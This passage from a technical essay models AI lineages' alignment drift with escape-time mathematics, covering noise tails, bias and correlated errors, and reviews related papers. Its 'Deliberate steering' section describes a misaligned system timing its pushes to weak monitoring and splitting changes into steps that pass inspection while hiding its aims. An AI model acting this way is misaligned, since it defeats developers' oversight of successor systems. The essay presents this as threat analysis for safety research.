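The map 0.8x + 0.2x³/9, with its edge at 3, belongs to the same family. With σ = 0.5, Kramers' formula gives it an expected lifetime of about 400 generations. A lineage that kept removing a fifth of its error each generation all the way out to 3 would have an expected lifetime of at least 3,100 generations.

When the pull fades, a lineage can also escape through smaller kicks. On the most likely path out of the cubic basin, no kick is larger than about 0.8σ, whereas the last kick would be 1.9σ with a straight-line map and the same a. Kicks of at least 0.8σ in a given direction occur more than once every five generations on average. Along this path, the error takes about 30 generations to grow from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone inspecting the lineage one generation at a time would see no unusual step, but someone who compared each system with its ancestor 20 generations earlier would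 have a much better chance of noticing the change.

Kramers' formula estimates how long a lineage takes to leave the basin for good. A lineage exactly on the edge is about as likely to fall back as to go on, so the first crossing comes earlier than the final departure, by a factor of up to two. In the worked example, the first-passage time to the edge is therefore between 1,650 and 3,300 generations.

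### What discrete generations change

Mathematicians have shown that the exponential law for a continuously drifting particle also holds for processes that move in steps, as a lineage does from one system to the next. Kifer (1990), in *A Discrete-Time Version of the Wentzell-Friedlin Theory*, extended the theory of small random disturbances to Markov chains, stepwise processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. Morrow and Sawyer, in *Large Deviation Results for a Class of Markov Chains*, studied chains from population genetics and found that the exit time grows exponentially, with a constant given by a minimisation problem. Their result holds whether the expected change per generation stays the same size or shrinks as the population gets larger.

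When each generation makes a small correction, the exponent for reaching a point in discrete steps is lower than Kramers' value by about half the square of the pull at that point, divided by σ². For the linear map with a = 0.9, a threshold at 1 and σ² = 0.01, Kramers' exponent would be 10. The pull at the threshold is 0.1, so the reduction is 0.005/0.01 = 0.5, which gives the exact value of 9.5.

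At a true edge the pull is zero, so this correction disappears. In the cubic example, the discrete exponent is within about 1% of 5. Even for x², where a single generation can remove nearly all of an error, Kramers' method gives a coefficient of 0.333 for 1/σ² in the exponent, compared with the exact 0.318. This small difference can still matter when the noise is weak. At σ = 0.1, it changes the exponential almost fivefold.

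The multiplying factor is harder to calculate. Reimann and Talkner worked on escape from noisy maps in the 1990s, and Demaeyer and Gaspard later derived a complete formula for a map with one stable and one unstable fixed point. Their factor depends on the slope and curvature of the map at every step of the most likely escape path, rather than only on the slopes at the two fixed points as in Kramers' formula, because the lineage's exact landing points matter when jumps are large.

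Demaeyer and Gaspard checked the formula against simulations of two standard maps. Each simulated trajectory started at the stable point and counted as escaped once it was more than 100 units from zero, far outside the basin. They ran the simulations at six noise levels and extracted the exponent and the multiplying factor from the escape rates. Theory and simulation agreed, with estimated relative errors of 4 to 5% for the exponent and about 25% for the factor. The continuous formula also agreed where it was expected to, when the two fixed points were close together and both slopes were near 1. They tested only Gaussian noise of constant size, so their results support the mathematics for that case but aren't evidence about whether training errors behave that way.

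### The easiest exit decides

A real system can go wrong in more than one way, so its alignment error is a point in a space with several dimensions. The edge of the basin is then a surface around the centre, and the quasi-potential varies along it. When noise is weak, nearly all lineages leave near the point on the edge where the quasi-potential is lowest, just as water filling a valley spills over the lowest pass.

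Suppose a lineage has two independent kinds of error. Both follow the cubic map with σ = 0.1 and edges at 1 and −1, but each generation removes 10% of a small error of the first kind and only 5% of the second. The first kind alone would give an expected lifetime of 3,300 generations, and the second alone about 540. Their chances of causing escape in each generation add, so the lineage is expected to last about 465 generations, and 86% of failures come from the second kind. With σ = 0.05, that share rises to 99.99%, so improving correction of the first kind would barely increase the expected lifetime.

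A lineage escapes sooner in a direction with no pull, because the error follows a random walk there and the expected lifetime is only about R²/σ². With R = 1 and σ = 0.1, that is 100 generations, compared with 3,300 for a fading pull. Halving the noise raises the lifetime to only 400 generations with no pull, but from thousands to billions with a fading pull.

The expected lifetime also depends on the number of uncorrected directions. If failure depends on the total distance from the intended aims, ten such directions make the average squared distance grow ten times as fast as one would, and the expected lifetime falls to little more than ten generations.

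People may leave some differences between systems uncorrected because they don't care about them, and a lineage can drift along these directions forever without harm. The dangerous directions are those that matter but that neither people nor the AI systems check. In Christiano's argument, a corrigible system tries to find out what its overseer would want corrected. This offers some protection, but only against errors that somebody could notice. An average correction rate over many tests is a poor guide to how long a lineage stays aligned if the tests leave out one dangerous direction.

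### Published models of AI drift

Several published models describe AI systems that drift, and some use the same mathematics. The closest is *A Stochastic Dynamical Theory of LLM Self-Adversariality*, by Jack David Carson, which follows a single chain of thought rather than a lineage. Its variable is severity, a number from 0 to 1 for how biased or toxic a model's reasoning is at a given moment, and a unit of time corresponds to a small batch of generated text. Severity has an average drift of

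αx(1 − x) − βx² + γ

The first term represents a model elaborating on its own earlier bias, the second represents the effect of alignment training, and the third represents bias that appears spontaneously. Carson adds noise that grows with severity, then writes an equation for the average time until severity first passes a harmful level. This time depends exponentially on the ratio of drift to noise variance, integrated over severity, as in Kramers' formula.

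The drift equation doesn't produce a critical threshold beyond which severity runs away, although Carson describes one for α larger than β. If γ is zero, the drift is positive below α/(α + β) and negative above it, so severity settles at that value from either side. The value is 0.25 when α = 1 and β = 3, and 0.75 when α = 3 and β = 1. Changing the balance between α and β moves this resting point smoothly, and a small positive γ raises it only slightly. The model therefore has a danger threshold but no basin edge. Carson doesn't fit any of the parameters to language model data, and says that doing so would take carefully controlled experiments.

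A second candidate, *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026), does not contain an escape model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) credits it with a stochastic diffusion model and a finding that drift diverges after about 1,000 interactions, but the cited paper contains no diffusion process, no simulations and no such finding.

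Lam and colleagues prove an upper bound on error. An agent that keeps summarising its own memories can distort them a little each time, until "I like mild spicy food" becomes a love of very spicy food. If each step adds at most a fixed error, the total after T steps is at most T times that error. If the agent also checks its memory against an unchangeable record every N steps, the total stays below roughly N times that error, however long the agent runs. The proof assumes that each check brings the memory back to within a fixed distance of the truth, which is hard to ensure in practice. It adds up worst-case errors and ignores that independent errors tend to cancel, so it gives no average time to failure. Lam and colleagues propose testing their prediction on conversations of more than 100 turns but report no such test.

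*Agent Drift* (2026) also concerns change within a running system, whose behaviour shifts over long interactions while its parameters stay the same. Such drift could add to σ if a drifting agent trains the next model, but the paper doesn't cover successor models.

Other models have a pull or a threshold but no random escape. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), human verification raises alignment, and the gap between what AI agents can execute and what people can afford to verify lowers it. If the two forces are equally strong, alignment settles at one half, and if verification stops, it decays exponentially towards zero. The equation has one resting point and a linear pull, so it would have no basin edge even with noise added. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (2025) includes noise, but the noise raises the level of alignment an agent needs to keep improving. Alignment here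 means the match between the agent's internal score and an external benchmark, and the paper presents its rule for how that match decays as a heuristic.

*SAHOO* (2026) reports drift scores of 0.32 to 0.35 for systems that improve themselves under safeguards, below a critical level of 0.44. The margin is about 0.1, but estimating a lifetime from it also requires the noise scale and the pull. If the score typically changed by 0.01 at random from one round to the next, the critical level would be about ten noise scales away. With changes of 0.05, it would be two noise scales away, and ordinary fluctuations would soon reach it.

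In the simulations in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the population takes a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations, depending on the conditions, to come close to the type of AI that reproduces best. These figures resemble the lifetimes in the worked examples, but they come from a different process. Selection moves the population steadily towards that type, so the change doesn't depend on a rare run of errors.

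## Heavy-tailed, bounded, correlated and one-sided errors

The lifetimes so far are for random errors that are Gaussian, average zero and are independent across generations. If any of these conditions fails, the expected lifetime can change greatly even if σ stays the same. The base case is a = 0.8, σ = 0.1 and R = 0.5, for which Gaussian noise gives an expected lifetime of somewhat over 500 generations. All the numbers are illustrations, not estimates for real AI systems.

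Suppose a coin toss decides each generation's kick, with +0.1 for heads and −0.1 for tails. The standard deviation is still 0.1, and the correction and basin width are also the same as before. Even a lineage that gets heads every time moves through errors of 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244 towards 0.5 but never reaches it, so its lifetime is infinite. The lifetime differs because of the tails of the noise distribution, meaning how fast the chance of a kick falls as the kick gets larger.

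### One large kick

A noise distribution has heavy tails if the chance of a kick larger than kσ, where σ is the noise scale, falls slowly as k grows. For Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of σ, this chance falls like k⁻³. Moderate kicks are about as common as under Gaussian noise, with 4.1% exceeding 2σ compared with 4.6%. But a kick above 5σ comes about once in 309 generations, compared with once in 1.7 million for Gaussian noise.

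Heavy-tailed noise changes the most likely way out of the basin. Suppose the edge is 10σ away. A lineage can reach it with one kick of 10σ or with two successive kicks of about 5.6σ, since 0.8 × 5.6 + 5.6 is about 10. Two kicks of at least that size are about 25 million times more likely than the single large one under Gaussian noise, but about 150 times less likely under the heavy-tailed noise. Doubling the size of a heavy-tailed kick makes it only about eight times rarer, so a lineage is more likely to get one very large kick than several fairly large ones in a row.

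The expected lifetime is then close to the average wait for a single kick larger than R, which grows like (R/σ)³. Doubling R/σ from 5 to 10 multiplies the lifetime by about 8. Under Gaussian noise, the same change multiplies the exponential factor by about 700,000.

The next table also includes Laplace noise, whose tails fall exponentially with the size of the kick, rather than with its square as Gaussian tails do. The Gaussian column gives the lower bound on the lifetime, calculated from the long-run share of time beyond the edge with a = 0.8. The other two columns give the average wait for one kick larger than R, which is an upper bound on the lifetime because an inherited error can only make an exit more likely.

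| Distance to edge, R/σ | Gaussian noise, at least | Laplace noise, at most | Cubic tail, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 370 | 1,180 | 309 |
| 10 | 507 million | 1.4 million | 2,385 |
| 20 | 2.8 × 10^32 | 1.9 × 10^12 | 18,900 |

The type of noise makes little difference in the first row but changes the lifetime by a factor of more than 200,000 in the second. If the tail were cubic, halving the noise in the base case would increase the lifetime roughly tenfold, rather than the millionfold a developer might expect.

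Högnäs and Jung give results for two non-Gaussian distributions in the same generation-by-generation model. With Laplace noise, the logarithm of T grows in proportion to R/σ. With Cauchy noise, whose tail falls only like 1/k, T is at most about (π/2) × R/σ when the noise is weak, which is about 8 generations if R/σ is 5. Neither result contains the contraction factor a. A single kick is also the most likely way out of the basin when the noise is the difference between two random counts, which might be the case if faults came in whole numbers.

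### Why width matters more than depth

Imkeller and Pavlyukevich (2004), in *First exit times of solutions of non-linear stochastic differential equations*, proved a similar result for a particle that drifts continuously and sometimes jumps. Greenland ice cores motivated the work, because they record that the North Atlantic region repeatedly warmed by 5 to 10°C within a few decades. The proof splits the noise into small and large jumps. The small jumps barely disturb the particle's return to the centre, which takes far less time than the wait for the next large jump. Nearly every large jump therefore starts close to the centre, and the particle leaves when one of them is longer than the distance to an edge.

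If the edges are at distances R₁ and R₂ and the tail falls like k^(−α), the mean exit time is about

T ≈ α / [σ^α × (R₁^(−α) + R₂^(−α))]

where σ is the scale of the jumps. Unlike Kramers' formula, this one contains only the distances to the edges, not the depth of the basin or the slopes of the map. The nearer edge also no longer accounts for almost every exit. With a cubic tail and one edge twice as far away as the other, the same reasoning gives the farther edge a ninth of the exits.

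Imkeller and Pavlyukevich's proof covers values of α below 2, for which the noise has infinite variance. Wang and Rhee's *First-Exit Time Analysis for Truncated Heavy-Tailed Dynamical Systems* (2026) covers every power above 1, including the cube. Both results assume that each step corrects only a little of the error. But the argument also applies at a = 0.8, because such a lineage loses about nine-tenths of any error within ten generations, while the kicks that matter are hundreds or thousands of generations apart.

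Fading pull has very little effect under heavy-tailed noise, although it cut the lifetime from at least 76,000 generations to about 3,300 in the Gaussian example with a = 0.9. With a cubic tail and the same edge at 10σ, the lineage lasts at most 2,385 generations on average whether or not the pull fades. Perfect correction (a = 0) would not raise that limit, though under Gaussian noise it would raise the lifetime to about 10^23 generations.

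A lineage that exits by one large kick also looks ordinary until the generation in which it fails, whereas the gradual climb under Gaussian noise gives advance warning. But the failure is a single large change, which is easier to notice than a run of moderate ones.

### Kicks with a maximum size

Developers may prevent the largest kicks, for example with release tests that reject large changes. They already use gradient clipping, which limits how far one training update can move a model's parameters. Wang and Rhee analyze heavy-tailed noise with a cap on the size of each kick. If the cap is smaller than the distance to the edge of the basin, escape takes more than one kick, and the lifetime depends on the minimum number needed, J. In one dimension, J is the distance divided by the cap, rounded up.

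In their model, a step size η scales both the correction and the noise, and if escape takes J large jumps, the exit time grows like 1/η^(1 + J(α − 1)). A jump large enough to matter has a chance of about η^α at each step. The other J − 1 jumps have to arrive before the correction undoes the first, which takes about 1/η steps, so each contributes a factor of η^(α − 1). For a cubic tail, the exit time grows with the third power of 1/η if one jump is enough, the fifth power if two are needed and the seventh if three are. As the cap on jump size is gradually lowered, the exit time therefore rises sharply whenever escape starts to require another jump. Wang and Rhee illustrated these sharp rises in simulations with α = 1.2, some of which they had to stop after 50 million steps.

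A lineage with a = 0.8 loses a fifth of its error between kicks, so it may need more kicks than this count suggests. After J consecutive kicks of the maximum size c, the error is 5c(1 − 0.8^J). The table shows how many such kicks it takes to reach 0.5.

| Largest possible kick | Distance divided by cap, rounded up | Kicks needed when a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 4 |
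| 0.15 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.11 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 5 | no number is enough |

With a cap of 0.3, the two kicks must come in successive generations, because a delay of one generation would leave the total at 0.492, too small for an exit. The chance of an exit is then roughly proportional to the sixth power of σ, so halving σ multiplies the lifetime by about 64 instead of 8.

The last row generalizes the coin-toss example. If no kick exceeds R(1 − a), which is 0.1 here, a lineage that starts at zero never leaves the basin, whatever the shape of the kick distribution. An error of 0.5 shrinks to 0.4 before the next kick, so a kick of at most 0.1 cannot take it past 0.5.

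For a curved map, the corresponding limit is the largest pull anywhere in the basin. The pull is zero at the edge, but a lineage with small enough kicks never gets that far. If the pull is 0.1(x − x³), it is largest at an error of 0.577, where it equals 0.0385, so a lineage whose kicks stay below 0.0385 cannot get past that point. The straight-line formula would give a limit of 0.1, more than twice the correct value.

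A cap is useful only if it is low enough. Tong, Ikeda and Kawasumi (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for SGD under β-Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise*, note that noise from sampling a finite dataset always has a maximum for a given state of the model, but that knowing this is not enough by itself because the scale also matters. In the base case, a single kick could still carry the lineage out of the basin if the cap were above 0.5. A history of small kicks is also weak evidence of a cap. With the cubic tail described above, a developer watching 100 generations would have a 72% chance of seeing no kick above 5σ.

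### The dispute over gradient noise

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether the noise in neural-network training has heavy tails. Most networks learn by some form of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters using the gradient from a small random batch of training data. Gradient noise is the difference between that gradient and the one for the whole dataset. *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) estimated the noise's tail index, which is 2 for a Gaussian and lower for heavier tails. The estimates were far below 2 for every network size tested, and they did not rise with larger batches, although averaging over more examples should bring the noise closer to a Gaussian.

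*On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes combining the noise of all parameters into one list before estimating the tail index. The main objection is that some parameters have much noisier gradients than others, and a mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians can look heavy-tailed even if each parameter's own noise is Gaussian.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, tested the two cases separately on an untrained LeNet, a small image classifier with about 62,000 parameters, using a standard set of images. When they compared gradients across parameters at one moment, a power law passed the test in 81.8% of cases. When they compared each parameter's gradients across batches, a power law passed for none of the parameters and a Gaussian passed for 66.8% of them. The noise in the remaining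 third fit neither. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) likewise found that the noise becomes Gaussian once the batches are large enough.

Battash and Lindenbaum (2023), in *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, replied with fits to individual parameters. They sampled 150 parameters from each of three larger image classifiers and compared a Gaussian with a heavy-tailed family of distributions. When each parameter had its own tail index, the heavy-tailed family fitted better in all three networks, with an error of 0.65 against 1.39 in the smallest. When all parameters shared one index, the Gaussian fitted better in all three. The heavy-tailed family includes the Gaussian as a special case and has an extra number to adjust, which weakens the first comparison. The overall fitting error also depends mostly on common values, so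 it is a poor test of the rarest values, on which exits depend.

The question was still open in late 2026. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports heavy-tailed noise in the training of nanoGPT, a small language model, but estimates the tail index with the disputed 2019 method. Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning*, report evidence of heavy tails in language models fine-tuned by training a small number of added parameters. Tong and colleagues describe the precise tail law as still under debate, as do Huang and Deng (2026) in their review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*. The review also cites work that attributes heavy-tailed gradients in language models to the uneven frequency of words rather than to the training method.

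### Heavy tails from uneven correction

Heavy-tailed errors can also arise from purely Gaussian noise if the strength of correction varies at random. *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) gives an example with one parameter and Gaussian data, in which each training step multiplies the current error by a random factor, usually smaller than 1 in size but occasionally larger. The long-run errors follow a power law with an exponent of about 2.9. *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (2020) found heavy tails in a similar setting, linear regression with all-Gaussian data, and showed that they depend on the step size and the batch size.

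The same mechanism could operate in a lineage. Suppose that a is 0.7 in most generations but 1.7 in a random tenth of them, which keeps its average at 0.8. By a standard result on such processes, the tail exponent is the power p at which the average of a^p equals 1, which here is about 3.9. Doubling R/σ would then multiply the lifetime by only about 14, even though every kick is Gaussian. The lineage would typically exit after a few amplifying generations close together. A developer could not detect this risk from the average of a alone.

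### Why escape in one training run is a different problem

Much of the research on gradient noise is about how a model's parameters escape from a minimum of the training loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. Here, the barrier is a rise in the loss and one step is one update. Escape is often desirable because it can move the model from a sharp minimum to a flatter one, and many researchers associate flat minima with better performance on new data. Huang and Deng also describe a theoretical result in which the escape rate depends on the logarithm of the loss barrier, so it follows a power law in the learning rate instead of Kramers' exponential.

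In a lineage, each step is a whole generation, and the relevant distance is between the system's aims and the intended ones. A model can move to another minimum of the loss and keep the same aims. It can also acquire different aims without crossing a loss barrier, since separate minima are often connected by paths along which the loss stays close to zero. The time a model takes to escape a loss minimum therefore can't be used as an estimate of the time a lineage takes to escape an alignment basin.

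The noise also differs, because the kick in one generation is the sum of a very large number of gradient errors from an entire training run. If those errors were independent and had a cubic tail, their sum would be nearly Gaussian in the middle and keep a cubic tail far out. At a given number of standard deviations, that tail would be lower by a factor of √n after n updates, or a thousand times lower after a million. If the tail index were below 2, summing would not make the errors nearly Gaussian, and the kicks could be very heavy-tailed.

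Other errors do not average out within a run. A bug in the reward or a misunderstood instruction to the system in charge of training can affect every update in the same direction. Such mistakes seem more likely than gradient noise to cause very large kicks between generations, although there appear to be no published measurements of how often they happen or how large they are.

### A steady push in one direction

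A constant push of b per generation, which a grader's unchanging blind spot might cause, moves the lineage's resting point from zero to b/(1 − a). With b = 0.05, half the noise scale, the resting point is 0.25, halfway to the edge. The nearer edge is only 1.5 long-run standard deviations away, and the error would be beyond it in about one generation in 15. The first exit takes longer than 15 generations because those generations come in clusters and the lineage starts at zero, farther from that edge than the new resting point is. The expected lifetime is about 40 generations, down from more than 500.

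Halving the noise would raise this only to about a thousand generations, compared with at least 507 million without the push. Less noise narrows the spread around the resting point but doesn't move the resting point back, while better correction does both. Lowering a from 0.8 to 0.6 moves the resting point to 0.125 and puts the edge three long-run standard deviations away, the same number as halving the noise gives. The advantage of reducing noise over improving correction therefore depends on the errors having no consistent direction.

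A large enough push takes the lineage out of the basin even without noise. In the straight-line case, the limit is again R(1 − a), or 0.1. A push of 0.15 takes a noise-free lineage from zero past 0.5 in five generations. If the pull fades toward the edge of the basin, the limit is the largest pull in the basin. With a pull of 0.1(x − x³), a push above 0.0385 leaves no resting point inside the basin.

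### Errors that carry over

Some errors persist for a while, which places them between constant bias and independent noise. Successive systems trained on much the same data will share its gaps and mistakes until somebody replaces it. A flawed grader has a similar effect if developers use it for several generations. If the whole kick came from the grader, and each generation had an even chance of keeping the previous generation's grader, the correlation would be 0.5 between successive kicks, 0.25 between kicks two generations apart, and so on.

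Correlation widens the spread because the next kick tends to have the same sign as the error already present. If ρ is the correlation between successive kicks, the average product of the current error and the next kick is ρσ²/(1 − aρ) instead of zero. Adding this to the earlier rule for the variance gives

long-run variance = σ²/(1 − a²) × (1 + aρ)/(1 − aρ)

With a = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the last factor is 1.4/0.6, or about 2.33. Jung's theorem for several kinds of error implies that, for Gaussian kicks, the exponent in the expected lifetime is inversely proportional to the long-run variance.

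| Correlation between successive kicks | Variance multiplied by | Distance to edge, in long-run standard deviations | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.43 | 4.6 | 10.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 6.14 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the lineage would spend one generation in 20 beyond the edge, compared with one in 370 for independent kicks, and its expected lifetime would fall to several dozen generations. The spread is the same as if σ had risen from 0.1 to 0.153. Each kick still has a standard deviation of 0.1, so developers could detect the correlation only by comparing the direction of the errors in successive generations.

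Negative correlation between successive errors lengthens the lineage's lifetime because the errors partly cancel. Developers might achieve this by choosing new data or a new grader with different weaknesses from the last. With a correlation of −0.5, the lineage would last at least 217,000 generations on average. Replacing a grader can therefore lengthen the lifetime even if the new one is no more accurate, as long as it makes different mistakes.

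### Deliberate steering

A misaligned system that helps to train its successor might choose the errors it introduces. The escape formulas don't apply to such errors, however small, because the formulas assume that each error is equally likely to push in either direction, which makes a long run in one direction rare. A system that chooses the direction can produce such a run deliberately.

Suppose it adds 0.12 to the error in every generation. In the base case, chance alone produces a kick at least that large, in either direction, in 23% of generations, so no single step would stand out. The error still passes 0.5 in the ninth generation. The probability that nine independent Gaussian kicks in a row would all be at least that large in a given direction is about 3.5 in a billion.

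The succession map could include a constant push as a bias, but a system that steers can respond to what developers do. It can push only when monitoring is weak, or divide a large change into steps that each pass inspection. The values of a and σ measured under observation would then not hold in the generations that matter. There would be no fixed distribution of kicks from which to calculate a lifetime, so the estimate would be void.

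By Christiano's argument, such a system is already outside the basin, and the expected lifetime covers only the time before the lineage left it. However, a system hiding its aims could be outside the basin while its measured error is close to zero.

The result for kicks with a maximum size still holds, because it doesn't depend on probability. If no kick is larger than R(1 − a), a lineage that starts at zero error stays inside the basin even when every kick is deliberately aimed in the worst direction. This condition is hard to meet, because both the cap and the correction would have to withstand a system that is trying to weaken them.

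## From expected lifetime to the chance of surviving a given number of generations

A lineage with an expected lifetime of 500 generations has only a 37% chance of lasting that long, because a few very long-lived lineages pull up the average. Developers who plan a fixed number of generations need to know the chance of surviving that many. Once a lineage has settled in its basin, they can calculate this chance directly from its expected lifetime, T.

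### A constant chance of failure

Correction gradually shrinks the initial error. With a = 0.8, about 11% of it remains after 10 generations and 1% after 20. By then, the errors of the lineages still in the basin have settled into a fixed distribution, called the quasi-stationary distribution. The next error depends only on the current one, so the same share of the surviving lineages leaves at every step, whether they have lasted 50 generations or 5,000.

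This share is h, the failure chance per generation. An event with a constant chance h takes 1/h steps on average, so h = 1/T. The chance of surviving N generations is therefore

(1 − h)^N ≈ e^(−N/T)

In the base example, the expected lifetime T is about 500 generations and the chance of failure per generation h is about 0.2%. A tenth of such lineages have failed by generation 53 and half by generation 347, while 5% last beyond generation 1,500. The formula works only when T is much longer than the time a lineage takes to settle, so it fails when ordinary fluctuations already reach the edge of the basin.

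The next table gives the expected lifetime that keeps the total risk below a chosen level.

| Generations planned | 10% risk | 1% risk | 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,990 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 950 | 9,950 | 100,000 |

For small risks, T has to be roughly the number of generations divided by the acceptable risk. Keeping the risk to 1% over 20 generations requires a T near 2,000, about four times the base value. With Gaussian noise, a small reduction in σ, from 0.1 to about 0.088, would be enough.

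### Starting near the edge

A lineage that starts off-centre can face most of its risk of exit before it settles. Suppose the first system in the base example has an error of 0.4, inside the edge at 0.5. Correction reduces the average error to 0.32 in the next generation, but a kick of only 1.8σ would then push it past the edge. The table shows the chance that the error is beyond the edge in each generation.

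| Generation | Average error after starting at 0.4 | Beyond the edge, starting at 0.4 | Beyond the edge, starting at 0 | Beyond the edge, settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 3.6% | 0.00006% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.26 | 2.8% | 0.01% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 2.0% | 0.05% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 1.4% | 0.10% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 1.0% | 0.15% | 0.27% |
| Sum | | 10.7% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

Each sum is an upper limit on the chance of an exit within five generations, because it counts a lineage once for every generation it spends outside. For the off-centre start, the true chance is between 3.6%, the chance of leaving in the first generation, and the upper limit of 10.7%. A settled lineage takes roughly 20 to 50 generations to accumulate that much risk.

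The starting error accounts for more of the risk when training is less noisy. With σ = 0.05, a lineage that starts with an error of 0.4 has about a 1 in 6,300 chance of leaving the basin in its first generation. A settled lineage with the same noise lasts at least 507 million generations on average, so the first generation carries as much risk as at least 80,000 settled ones. Over 20 generations, almost all the risk therefore comes from the starting error.

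### A billion self-modifications

Researchers were debating how the chance of failure accumulates long before AI systems wrote much of their own code. On 6 June 2013, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky posted *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, about programs that build successors with the same goals. LessWrong's *tiling agents* explains that an agent in a deterministic logical system could trust its successors if it could prove that their conclusions will be true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, is an obstacle to such proofs.

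Yudkowsky explained in online discussions that he wanted something as strong as proof because a program might modify itself a billion times. If each modification has an independent chance of corrupting the program's goals, one of them almost certainly will. He therefore looked for methods that leave no independent chance of failure at each step, and thought they might exist because a computer chip is a highly deterministic environment.

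The conclusion depends on how small the chance of failure per step is. Over a billion steps, a one-in-a-million chance per step makes failure practically certain, a one-in-a-billion chance makes it 63% likely, and a one-in-ten-billion chance makes it only 9.5% likely. One commenter claimed that a system content with that last figure would be doomed too, but that would be true only over a far longer run.

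With Gaussian noise, such tiny chances don't require extraordinary precision. If σ in the base example were 0.044 instead of 0.1, the total risk over a billion generations would be below 1%. With the cubic tail described earlier, the noise would have to be about 700 times smaller. Yudkowsky's worry is therefore much stronger if the errors have heavy tails.

### Would later systems repair the faults?

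Critics replied that a later generation, perhaps the fourth or tenth, might repair a fault its designers had missed. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that the fault might lie in the part of the program that decides what to change. A program that mislabels its own bugs has no particular tendency to fix them and may add more.

Another reply was that repair works only if corrections tend to lead to the right outcome. Many different faulty programs might be corrected until they competently pursue *some* goal, but it is hard to see why that would be the goal people intended. This is the dispute over whether an alignment basin exists, and Christiano's argument for corrigibility is one answer to it.

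But repair alone doesn't make the failure chance h fall over time. The succession map already includes repair, so h stays constant if the map and the noise are fixed. It falls only if later systems get better at correction, add less noise or have a wider basin. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), likewise rejects the idea that AI development is like rolling dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because the choices of developers and governments change the risk. If they keep improving correction, reducing noise and widening the basin, a single value of T no longer describes the lineage.

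### When the total risk stays finite

In the 2013 discussion, a critic pointed out that failure chances of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on add up to less than 2% (about 1.11%), even over infinitely many steps. The critic compared a self-improving AI to the Chinese economy, which was stagnant for a long time but then grew much more dependably. Another participant asked why the chances should fall if they were independent, and thought it implausible that the program would get enough outside help.

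Independence is not the deciding condition. Let h(n) be the chance that a lineage fails in generation n *given that it has survived until then*. Whether or not the failures are related, the chance of surviving N generations is exactly

(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(N))

The chance of surviving forever is the product of the factors 1 − h(n), and it is above zero only if the sum h(1) + h(2) + … is finite. Each factor is at most e^(−h(n)), so the product is at most e raised to minus the sum, which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. The product is also at least 1 minus the sum. If the sum is finite, the terms after some generation add up to less than 1, so a lineage that reaches that generation has a positive chance of never failing.

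A lineage can be certain to fail eventually even if its chance of failing, h(n), falls with each generation n. If h(n) is 0.01/n, the sum over all generations is infinite and every lineage eventually fails, though about 81% survive a billion generations, whereas if h(n) is 0.01/n², the sum is 1.6% and about 98% survive forever. For any lineage that people are likely to build, the size of the sum over the planned generations matters more than whether the sum would grow without limit.

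With Gaussian noise, a slow improvement in training is enough to make the sum finite, because σ² is in the denominator of an exponent. It only has to fall somewhat faster than a constant divided by the logarithm of n. In the base example, suppose σ² = 0.045/(4.5 + 2 ln n). The noise scale is then 0.1 in the first generation, 0.070 in the tenth, 0.057 in the hundredth and 0.031 in the billionth. The chances of being beyond the edge in each generation add up to less than 0.1%, so at least 99.9% of lineages that start at zero would never leave.

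A cubic tail requires much faster improvement. The failure chance is then proportional to σ³, so σ has to fall faster than the cube root of 1/n, or more than a thousandfold over a billion generations. If the kicks have a low enough maximum size, σ doesn't have to fall, because every h(n) is already zero.

### The martingale proposal

A statistician in the 2013 discussion thought probability theory could provide the long-term guarantee Yudkowsky wanted from logic. The statistician proposed making the AI's changes follow a martingale, a random process whose next value is on average equal to its present value.

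Benja Fallenstein, another participant, worked out a version. Give each system a quality score between 0 and 1, where 0 is an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose that, whatever has happened so far, the next system's expected score is at least as high as the current system's score. The average score across lineages then never falls below its starting value. No score exceeds 1, so the average can't be higher than the share of lineages that have avoided catastrophe. A lineage that starts with a score of 0.99 therefore has at least a 99% chance of never reaching 0, even with randomness at every step.

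Fallenstein thought that this mostly restated the problem, because it doesn't say how to build a system that meets the condition. In the lineage equation, the condition can hold only if the noise disappears as a lineage approaches perfect alignment, so it fails for a constant σ, however strong the correction. A perfectly aligned system would have a score of 1, and any random error in its successor could only lower the score, so the expected score would fall.

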